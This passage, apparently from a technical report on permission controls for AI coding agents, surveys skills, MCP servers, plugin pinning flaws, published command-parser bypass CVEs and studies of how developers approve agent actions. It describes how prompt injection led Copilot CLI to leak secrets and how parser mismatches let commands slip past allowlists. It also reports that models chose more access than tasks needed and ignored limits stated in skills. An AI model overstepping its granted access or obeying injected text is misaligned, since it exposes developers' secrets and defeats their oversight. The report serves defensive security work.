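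A third approach uses skills as teaching material. When an agent passes part of a task to a subagent, it has to decide which files and tools the subagent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes the answer from skills, which often describe the tools and files for each step. Records of completed tasks are a poor guide because they show what a subagent opened rather than what it needed.

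In that study, a model turned skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher agent followed the procedures and assigned permissions to subagents. A judge model then discarded runs that failed the task or broke the assigned limits. The researchers kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs and removed the procedures before training, so that the trained model had to work out the permissions from the task alone.

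| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a test of managing subagents | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

Precision here is the share of granted permissions that the subagent needed. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, also improved on all three measures. In this test, tighter permissions went along with more completed tasks, although about two in five file permissions were still unnecessary after training. The method assumes that a skill accurately describes what each step requires. Given what Wu and colleagues found, anyone training a model this way should filter the skills first.

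### Models that choose more than they need

A model can select more privilege than a task needs before it runs anything, by choosing a more powerful skill. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 60 skills and 174 tools for email, online shopping and file management. Each skill and tool had one of five privilege levels, from viewing data to bulk or administrative control. The models saw ordinary descriptions that did not include these levels.

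The researchers made the broad options tempting by including many requests that either a narrow skill or a broad one could meet, with the broad one usually needing fewer details, such as a folder name. In the first test, the model chose a skill for each of 600 requests, and the correct answer was the least privileged skill that could do the job. In the second test, the model received an assigned skill with its full instructions and chose tools for each of 1,543 requests. The correct answer was the smallest set of low-privilege tools that could meet the request within the skill's stated limits.

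| | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Choosing tools for an assigned skill | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |

Li and colleagues counted a failure when a model chose too much access or gave no usable answer. For most models, nearly all failures were choices of too much access. Failure rates reached 92.0% when a broad option looked quicker or simpler, and 96.0% for requests close to a limit stated in the skill's instructions.

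The second test counted even one tool outside the correct set as too much access, even if that tool was fairly harmless. The prompts never asked the models to use as little access as possible, and the models named their choices without carrying out the tasks. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often coding agents cause harm, and newer models may do better.

The 96.0% figure is still a reason for caution about skill files. People often write limits into a skill's instructions, but these models frequently read such limits and then chose tools outside them. A limit that has to hold is safer in a deny rule or a subagent's tool list.

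### MCP servers and their tools

A developer enables an MCP server by adding it to the agent's configuration or installing a plugin that includes it. The configuration contains the command that starts a local server or the address of a remote one. A repository's own configuration can also start servers, as the previous section explained. Once connected, the server supplies the name and description of each of its tools, and the harness passes this list to the model.

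Permission rules identify a server's tools by name. Suppose a team connects a server for its bug tracker and adds the allow rule `mcp__tracker__search`. The harness can confirm that the model called `search`, but the search runs inside the server. If an update makes the tool record every query or edit the bug reports it finds, the rule still matches because the tool's name hasn't changed.

A tool's description doesn't prove what the tool does, because the server's author writes it and nothing checks it against the server's code. A tool described as read-only may also write. The model also reads the description, so a malicious author can use it for prompt injection. A deny rule stops the model from calling a tool but doesn't limit what the server does with the access it already has.

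Limiting the server itself is therefore safer. If the bug tracker's server only needs to read, the team can give it an access token that permits only reading. The limit then holds whatever names the server gives its tools. Hardy's compiler could have been limited in a similar way, by letting it write only to files for which it held a token.

According to Pan and colleagues, the research system AgentBound gives each MCP server a list of permissions modelled on Android's and enforces the list while the server runs. This addresses the weakness of self-description, because the server's author has to state what the server needs and the system limits it to that. AgentBound doesn't cover skills, whose instructions can steer an agent without a server, so a team that uses both skills and servers would need separate limits for each.

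### Plugins

A plugin installs several components at once. According to GitHub, a GitHub Copilot plugin can contain skills, hooks and configuration for MCP servers. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Cursor's maker Anysphere published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for distributing skills and MCP configurations. A common format makes plugins easier to reuse across tools, but it also lets one bad plugin reach more of them.

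Red Hat (2026) points out that every part of a Claude Code plugin inherits the user's full permissions. One part can call another, so a skill might use a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server. The user approves only the installation, not each of these steps. Someone who installs a plugin for its writing guide may therefore also start a server they have never heard of.

According to GitHub, organisations can use a managed policy to fix a plugin's status in Copilot CLI, which stops developers from enabling, disabling or redirecting that plugin on their own machines. A trusted repository can also extend the lists of MCP servers and skills that Copilot CLI blocks, according to GitHub's mid-2026 release notes, *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. This lets a project tighten the developer's limits, as deny rules do in Claude Code.

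### Plugin4Shell

Reviewing a plugin is useful only if the reviewed version is the one that runs. Marketplaces therefore let their operators pin a plugin by recording the exact version that someone has checked. In September 2026, *Plugin4Shell*, from the security company AIR, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't enforce the pin reliably. Each agent requested the pinned version but never verified that the code it installed was that version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report the reviewed version.

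The substituted code ran with the developer's access. No permission rule would have caught the substitution, because it happened during installation and not in a tool call. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin installed months earlier could change without any action by the developer.

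An attacker needed control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. A pin is meant to guard against these cases.

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is for the agent to compare a plugin's code with the pin after installing it, and to stop if they differ. The vendors' responses varied much more than one would expect for such a small fix.

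| Agent | Fixed in | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 (June 2026) | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | Digital Matters found no entry for one in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google told AIR that it had deprecated the tool and wouldn't patch it |

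AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. When Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages on September 27, it found no CVE number or vendor advisory. A developer who updates only for announced security fixes would have had no reason to install Claude Code 2.1.179. GitHub's documentation still said that a pinned Copilot plugin would stay the same if its repository changed, a guarantee the flaw breaks.

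AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine. That follows from how installation works. AIR also sells its own marketplace and says its customers weren't affected, so it has a commercial interest in the flaw being seen as severe. Users of an agent without a fix can turn off automatic plugin updates, as Trent recommends, and install only plugins whose repositories they have reason to trust.

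A working pin also covers only the plugin's own files. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on outside software, 2,830 did not fix the version of at least one package. A developer could review such a skill, pin it correctly and still run different code the next time the skill downloads that package.

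## What do published vulnerabilities show about rule checks?

No permission rule could have stopped the plugin flaw in the previous section, but researchers have also found many flaws in the rule checks. In some, the harness approved one action and the computer carried out another. In others, the harness applied its rules correctly, but a permitted action still did harm. A vendor can fix a misread command with an update, but if an allowed command can send a password to a stranger, the permission needs to be narrower.

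Almost all of these attacks begin with prompt injection, so the model itself proposes the harmful call.

### When the harness approved something other than what ran

A harness has to parse a command before the shell parses the same text by its own grammar. Where the two interpretations differ, an attacker can try to write a command that passes the harness's check but does something else in the shell.

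*Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes such a difference in Cursor (CVE-2025-62354). Cursor's parser mishandled a form of shell shorthand, so an unapproved command could run alongside a harmless one on the user's allowlist. HiddenLayer reported the flaw in July 2025, and Cursor confirmed a fix 99 days later. Versions 2.0 and later are unaffected.

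In its reply, Cursor called the allowlist "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended its sandbox on macOS. It was still building sandboxes for Linux and Windows, so on those systems a cautious developer's main alternative was to approve commands one by one. Developers use an allowlist to decide what may run while they aren't watching, so if injected text can get past the list, the agent can run commands they never allowed.

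Seven weeks after HiddenLayer's advisory, MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026) reported another flaw in the same list. Cursor ran certain shell built-ins (commands the shell carries out itself) even if they weren't on the allowlist. An attacker could use them to change environment variables so that an approved command still matched its rule but no longer behaved as the user expected.

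Two other products mishandled environment variables. According to the security company Rapid7, Warp, a terminal program with its own agent, checked commands against its denylist before handling variables set at the start of the line. The flaw affected Warp's default profile for unattended use, which had no sandbox and relied on the denylist to catch risky commands. Warp fixed it in a May 2026 version. In September, HiddenLayer published an advisory about a similar flaw in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent.

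Anthropic published four advisories about command parsing in Claude Code between August and December 2025. The earliest, MITRE's *Claude Code echo command allowed bypass of user approval prompt* (2025), describes a parsing error that let an untrusted command run without confirmation. A September advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), gives almost the same description of a flaw involving a search program. The November advisory concerned a text-editing program. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) explains that a fault in how Claude Code handled this program let the agent write to any file on the machine, despite a check meant to permit only reading. The December advisory, MITRE's *Claude Code Command Validation Bypass Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), also concerned the read-only check, which incorrectly handled the shell's word separation and programs' abbreviated options.

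The two read-only faults exposed even developers who had approved nothing, because Claude Code runs its built-in read-only commands without asking. Three outside teams, at Cymulate, NVIDIA and SpecterOps, reported the first three flaws, which suggests this part of the harness was a fairly obvious place to look.

Codex had a different flaw, which was that it trusted commands on a "safe" list by name, without accounting for dangerous arguments or for the other things git may do when it runs. Codex identified the program correctly, so better parsing alone would not have prevented the flaw. The security company Pillar disclosed it in July 2026 along with several sandbox escapes, which TechRadar covered in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI has patched the flaw.

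Cornelißen describes three more cases from advisories published in mid-October 2026:

- Mistral Vibe's parser missed a concealed command that the shell later ran.
- Roo Code, an agent that runs inside VS Code, removed part of a command before checking it. The shortened version looked harmless, but the shell ran the original.
- The Python version of the Claude Agent SDK passed a session ID to Claude Code without checking it, and Claude Code could read a crafted ID as an extra option. The option could start a program outside the SDK's permission checks.

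The SDK flaw had the highest severity of the three but probably the fewest possible victims. It affected only applications that accepted session IDs from outsiders, for example in a web address. The fault didn't involve the model, so neither a better-behaved model nor a stricter rule would have helped.

### When the rule worked and still permitted harm

Early versions of Claude Code came with a list of commands that Anthropic considered safe enough to run without approval. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) explains that the list was too broad, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking for approval. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

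Vendors' default lists also caused trouble in other tools. Roo Code's included `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-58374*, this command also runs scripts that the project defines, so a malicious repository could use it to run its own code if the developer had turned on automatic approval. In September 2026, HiddenLayer reported that Mistral Vibe had added 31 commands to its read-only list without checking which files they opened. The agent could then read files anywhere on the machine without asking, which could expose passwords to an attacker.

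A list of approved web domains can fail in two ways, and Claude Code had both problems within five months. One was a matching error, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) described in February 2026. Claude Code compared only the beginning of an address with the trusted names, so an attacker could register a longer name that began the same way and have it treated as trusted.

In the June flaw, Claude Code matched the domain correctly, but its web-fetching tool had built-in approval for all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) explains that requests to an attacker's pages on that site could secretly send out data, including files, environment variables and command output. The user's `--allowedTools` restrictions didn't apply to the built-in approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

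A developer can recreate this risk with an ordinary rule. `WebFetch` rules match only host names, so a rule that allows a site with many authors lets the agent fetch pages by any of them. Documentation sites run by a single organisation are safer to allow than code-hosting sites, though agents often need the latter.

These cases also show a limit of checking calls one at a time. Coding agents normally read configuration files and fetch web pages. The danger comes when what an agent reads in a file influences what it then fetches. An allow or deny rule can't express "use the network unless the session has read a secret". A hook could track what the agent had read, but its author would have to recognise every secret and every way of sending one.

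### The dispute over Copilot CLI

In October 2026, Adversa AI, the security company behind the TrustFall report, showed that a web page could make GitHub's Copilot CLI leak a developer's secrets (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). Copilot CLI was running in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without stopping to ask. The page contained disguised instructions that safety filters couldn't recognise, and the model followed them. The contents of a file that usually holds production passwords reached the test attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

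GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability, as *GitHub Copilot CLI、暗号化プロンプトで開発者の秘密情報を外部送信するサイバー攻撃を研究者が実証* (三村, 2026) also reports. Heaton, citing The Register, says GitHub's reason was that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

Adversa AI's main counterpoint is that users can't judge the risk. One model carried out the attack in half the attempts, while two others refused. Copilot CLI can choose the model automatically, and Adversa AI says the user then "does not choose, and does not see" which one handles the session. The same request on the same page could therefore be fairly safe one day and dangerous the next.

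GitHub has a reasonable case for how it classified the attack. As Heaton describes it, no rule check malfunctioned, and by selecting autopilot in Copilot CLI, the user had already given up the prompts that might have revealed the file being sent out. Anthropic did issue CVE numbers for the two Claude Code flaws with a similar result, but in those cases Anthropic's own defaults had removed the prompt.

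Its reasoning is weaker on who is responsible. Developers routinely look up web pages, and a developer who asks an agent to read one hasn't asked it to follow the page's instructions. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with a web page in place of the user who named the billing file. GitHub also decides which models the automatic setting can choose, so it could presumably exclude one that is much easier to steer than the others, even if it doesn't call the finding a vulnerability.

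Heaton advises developers to choose the model themselves, leave confirmation prompts on when the agent reads unfamiliar material, and keep production passwords off their own machines. The last measure is the most dependable because it works even if the model follows the page's instructions and the harness permits every call.

### Severity, fixes and evidence of attacks

The table lists the main cases by the month they became public. The severity ratings come from the CVE records and Cornelißen. "Mismatch" means a misread command, an unchecked input or a wrong assumption about a program, and "permitted harm" means the rule worked as written.

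| Date | Product | Kind of fault | Severity | Fixed in | Real attacks or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Code (CVE-2025-54795) | Mismatch: misread command | 8.7 (high) | 1.0.20 | No attacks reported |
| August 2025 | Claude Code (CVE-2025-55284) | Permitted harm: default command list too broad | 7.1 (high) | 1.0.4 | No attacks reported |
| November 2025 | Cursor (CVE-2025-62354) | Mismatch: misread command | 9.8 (critical) | 2.0 | Demonstration only |
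| December 2025 | Claude Code (CVE-2025-66032) | Mismatch: misread command | 8.7 (high) | 1.0.93 | Demonstration only |
| January 2026 | Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) | Mismatch: unchecked shell built-ins | 7.2 (high) | 2.3 | No attacks reported |
| June 2026 | Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316) | Permitted harm: whole website approved | 6.0 (medium) | 2.1.163 | No attacks reported |
| July 2026 | Codex CLI | Mismatch: command trusted by name | Not stated | Patched, version not stated | No attacks reported |
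| October 2026 | Copilot CLI | Permitted harm: autopilot obeyed a web page | Not stated | GitHub doesn't treat it as a vulnerability | Demonstration only |
| October 2026 | Mistral Vibe (CVE-2026-109429) | Mismatch: misread command | 8.8 (high) | 2.25.4 | No attacks reported |
| October 2026 | Roo Code (CVE-2026-110202) | Mismatch: misread command | 8.8 (high) | No fix; project has ended | Demonstration only |
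| October 2026 | Claude Agent SDK for Python (CVE-2026-96620) | Mismatch: unchecked session ID | Critical | 0.2.121 | No attacks reported |

None of these entries involves a reported attack on real victims, but this offers limited reassurance. The CVE records for the six Claude Code and Cursor flaws include CISA assessments, four made within an hour of publication and two within three days. The records show no later assessments. They therefore indicate whether an attack was known when each flaw became public, but provide very little information about the following months.

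CISA can also overlook a public demonstration when it assigns its label. It recorded "none" for HiddenLayer's Cursor flaw, which should mean that there were no attacks and no public examples of how to exploit it. But HiddenLayer's advisory of the same day contained a working example. CISA did record a proof of concept for the December flaw in Claude Code.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-62354* (2025) includes an estimate of how likely attackers are to use the Cursor flaw within 30 days, from a statistical model called EPSS. In October 2026, the estimate was 1.4%, higher than for about 71% of the flaws that the model covers. By then, any copy of Cursor updated in the previous year would have had the fix.

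Real attacks might also go unnoticed. The agent runs the harmful command from the developer's own account, where commands and network requests are routine. In the Copilot CLI demonstration, nothing on the screen showed the leak. The security company OffSeq found no evidence that anyone had exploited a March 2026 flaw in Roo Code, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

An advisory's publication date can also be a poor guide to when the flaw was fixed. Mistral's October advisory covers a flaw that the company had fixed about a month earlier, on September 12. Anthropic fixed the SDK flaw on July 17 and published the advisory three months later. The delay protects people who update promptly, because attackers learn of the flaw only after those users have the fix. But anyone who has pinned a tool to an older version gets no warning until the advisory appears.

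Anthropic reduces this problem for Claude Code by updating most copies automatically. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) says that Anthropic also forced users to stop using versions before 1.0.24. The two August 2025 flaws in the table are therefore mostly of historical interest.

### Did the fixes remove a class of fault?

Most of the parsing fixes seem to have removed only one instance of a mistake each, and Roo Code is the clearest example. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-57771* (2025) describes an early case, in which the parser mishandled some shell syntax and let extra commands run alongside an approved one. The developers fixed it in version 3.25.5. Two weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025) described the same kind of mistake with different syntax, fixed in 3.26.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) covers another from November, fixed in 3.26.7.

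At least five more followed in 2026, and four of them affect version 3.54.0, the final release. These include the October flaw in the table and one from July. In the July flaw, the parser replaced part of a command with a placeholder before checking that part for dangerous content, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026). The developers had been repairing this parser since the previous summer, and researchers were still finding gaps after the repairs stopped.

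The remaining two reports help explain why such faults recur. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* traces one to a symbol missing from the parser's list of shell operators. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* classifies the other as an "interpretation conflict", because Roo Code and the shell parsed the start of a comment differently. A parser that relies on a list of dangerous syntax needs that list to be complete, which is hard because the shell's grammar is large. Grammars also differ between shells, and the November 2025 flaw was specific to one shell.

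Mistral Vibe missed a concealed command even though it used an existing, general-purpose parser for shell commands. The parser reads the text without running it, but the shell can build part of a command as it runs. The security company Mindgard reported another fault of this type in Mistral Vibe, so the product has had at least three, counting the one involving environment variables.

A more general fix is to treat any unfamiliar syntax as unapproved, as Claude Code does in Manual mode and Codex does with its allow rules. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but it causes more prompts or refusals. It also works only when the parser detects syntax it can't handle. In many of the published cases, the parser produced a wrong result without flagging a problem.

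Claude Code's handling of symbolic links comes closer to fixing a whole class of vulnerabilities. In February 2026, GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026) reported that the agent could read a denied file by opening a link to it. Claude Code now checks both the link and its target, so the check doesn't depend on recognising a particular trick. Anthropic still had to close the related gap for linked folders later in the year.

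Other vendors learned about symbolic-link flaws separately. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that Wiz had found a symbolic-link flaw that bypassed approval in six products. The environment-variable faults in Cursor, Warp and Mistral Vibe also came to light separately, over about eight months. When a public advory describes a mistake in one coding agent, every other vendor should test for it, but apparently they often don't.

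Harm that the rules permit is easier to fix in one product than in general. Anthropic could shorten a list of safe commands or narrow access to an approved website, and each change removed that route. But an agent with any access to both the network and private files has some way of combining them to cause harm. Preventing this entirely would mean withholding one or the other for most tasks, which few developers would accept.

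Roo Code users can't expect even individual flaws to be fixed. Its developers archived the project on May 16, 2026, a day after the final release. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81837* (2026) quotes them as saying they no longer support it and "don't encourage anyone to use it". The extension can still be installed and still works, so users who don't follow the project's news might not realise that its known flaws are permanent. Cornelißen recommends moving to a maintained tool and notes that Cline, from which Roo Code grew, and its offshoot Kilo Code are both still being developed. These parsing flaws depend on automatic approval, so users can protect themselves from them by turning it off until they switch.

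Gemini CLI users face a similar decision because Google has deprecated that tool. Supported products can also remain vulnerable for a while. When The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight repository-configuration flaws in seven agents, four were still unpatched.

### Why the counts don't rank products

Claude Code accounts for four of the eleven rows in the table, more than any other product, but that doesn't make it the least secure. Anthropic publishes advisories, credits outsiders who report flaws and gives CVE numbers even to some medium-severity flaws. A vendor that fixed the same flaws without disclosing them would have fewer rows in the table, but its product would be no more secure.

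Some agents also get more scrutiny than others. Roo Code's parser is easier to study because its source is public, and both of VulnCheck's reports credit the same researcher, Minqiang Gui. One person working for a few weeks can noticeably change a product's CVE count. A little-known agent may have no CVEs because nobody has looked for vulnerabilities in it.

Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. In August 2026, Cursor fixed a flaw that let repositories run commands before the user had trusted them, then closed the report as "informative", as Mascellino reported in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (2026). Bug-reporting programmes normally use that label for findings that they don't treat as vulnerabilities. Cursor fixed the flaw in three days, so the label reflects its disclosure policy more than the risk. Anthropic declined the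 TrustFall report, and GitHub declined the Copilot CLI report.

A simple count of published vulnerabilities can also be too high, because it includes disputed ones. For example, OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, marks CVE-2026-35021 in the Claude Agent SDK as disputed.

Severity scores are hardly more reliable for comparing products. The January 2026 flaw in Cursor scores 7.2 in the official record, but Tenable's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) rates it 9.2, or critical. Both scores are based on the same assumptions about the attack and its effects. They differ only because the official score was lowered to reflect that no exploitation had been reported, a factor Tenable's score leaves out.

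HiddenLayer found the earlier Cursor flaw, issued its CVE number and scored it 9.8. The US National Vulnerability Database has deferred its own analysis of the flaw. HiddenLayer assumed that an attack would be simple and need no action from the user. The official score for the January flaw is based on a complex attack that needs particular conditions, although both flaws required a developer to let Cursor run allowlisted commands automatically. The two scores also use different versions of the scoring system. The gap between 9.8 and 7.2 is therefore poor evidence that one flaw was much worse than the other.

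Separate teams built the command checkers in Claude Code, Cursor, Mistral Vibe, Roo Code and Warp, and published vulnerabilities show that all five checkers approved or let through commands that their rules should have stopped. One confirmed case per product is enough to establish this, even if researchers examined some products more closely than others. These failures support the warnings from Anthropic and Cursor that text matching isn't a security boundary.

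Published vulnerabilities can't show how often permission rules succeed. If a deny rule blocks an injected command, the agent reports a refusal and the work continues, and nobody files a CVE. Because the published flaws include only failures, without the total number of attempts, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any product or for permission manifests as a whole.

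## Do developers check what they approve?

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many of the flaws in the previous section mattered because they let a command run without a prompt, on the assumption that a developer might have refused it. Anthropic cites the 93% as a sign that prompts offer less protection than this assumption implies, because people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

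The figure comes from usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, but the post doesn't give the period, the number of users or the kinds of action covered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August. The two figures don't establish a trend, since Anthropic may have counted differently each time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that developers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones has a 99% approval rate, only one percentage point lower than that of a developer who approves everything without reading it.

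Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, the outlines that Claude Code can present before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This shows that people object when they have a reason to, but a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does.

A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. For the August post, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

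The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where their own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with a reviewer model. The artificial setting is a less likely explanation for the drop from 17% to 5%, because everyone worked in the same one, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 93% figure.

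### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check an agent's code closely don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn.

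The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated or otherwise unusable, including five that identified themselves as bots or language models. They then dropped 251 that took less than 13 minutes, all from the social media and referral group, and seven more after manually reviewing suspicious answers. Removing so many submissions could have distorted the sample, but the main estimates were in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

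Respondents to the survey reported how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes developers who often approve just one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. The most common type was using the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. The least common was reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, but this figure is more worrying because a leaked password can't be made secret again.

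Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes to code line by line, were less likely to approve actions without checking them in four of the riskier categories, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. When a prompt shows only a command, the developer has to predict what it will change.

Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less closely. Of the 147 respondents who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

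The survey can't show that knowing about incidents makes developers careless, and the size of the gap is uncertain because the smaller group is so small. But the survey gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts. People who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving more without close review than others did, for six of the seven types.

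How much independence developers gave an agent depended more on the developer than on the work. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in independence ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Developers who granted more independence also tended to review actions less closely. Wu and colleagues therefore advise teams to agree on which actions may proceed freely and which need approval. Teams can record that agreement in a shared settings file, so that an agent's limits don't depend on who is using it.

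The survey also asked what would make people grant agents more autonomy. Among the 175 respondents who gave usable answers, 66% wanted more reliable work, 35% wanted to see what the agent does and why, 34% wanted firm bounds such as permissions and protection for sensitive data, and 19% wanted to be able to limit or undo mistakes. A permission manifest mainly supplies the bounds. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy without supervising every action, which is close to what manifests are meant to allow.

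Although 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### Where people draw the line

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people make these decisions. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held more widely. Of those surveyed, the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about prompts.

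Nearly half of them (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Anthropic's testers were different people in a different setting, but their results suggest that people overstate how carefully they read requests. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

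The table shows what made respondents more or less willing to grant a request.

| Request or situation | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| A controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Clearly limited access | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
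| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root) access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Deny rules suit the firm limits, because those limits don't depend on the task. Whether developers would allow deletion depends more on the circumstances. Only 23.4% would never allow it, and interviewees wanted to know why the agent was deleting something and whether they could get it back. An ask rule suits deletion better, provided the developer reads the prompt.

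Respondents were least concerned about letting an agent read, but reading is how an agent gets the sensitive data that most of them would never share. Claude Code doesn't ask before it reads files in the working directory, so a developer who wants to keep it from reading a password file there has to write a deny rule in advance.

In the survey, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred a prompt each time. Many participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise chose "ask" when they could set rules in advance. Prompting each time keeps the decision with a person but adds to the prompts that wear people out.

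Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. In current tools, a request to delete a file that git can restore may look much like a request to delete the only copy of a file.

They also want tools to distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions, so no rule check would have stopped it.

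A refusal can be just as ambiguous. An interviewee debugging with Codex refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action ("don't open my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password"). A deny rule can express the first but usually not the second.

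More information won't necessarily help developers check what they approve. Although 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, 42.1% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise vendors to make important or unexpected actions easy to find rather than just show more information.

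### When there was no prompt, or an unhelpful one

Reports of damage show why effective review can matter. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and others came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They covered 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that hadn't caused any known harm.

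The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels. A report could have several causes. The harness was a cause in 218 reports, the model in 168 and user review in 105.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues suggest that people choose this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

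Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval. A prompt might show a long, dense command that few people could interpret quickly, or a short one such as `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't reveal what the script contains. To check the short command, the developer would have had to open the script.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Richer displays, such as diffs, appear mainly for file edits.

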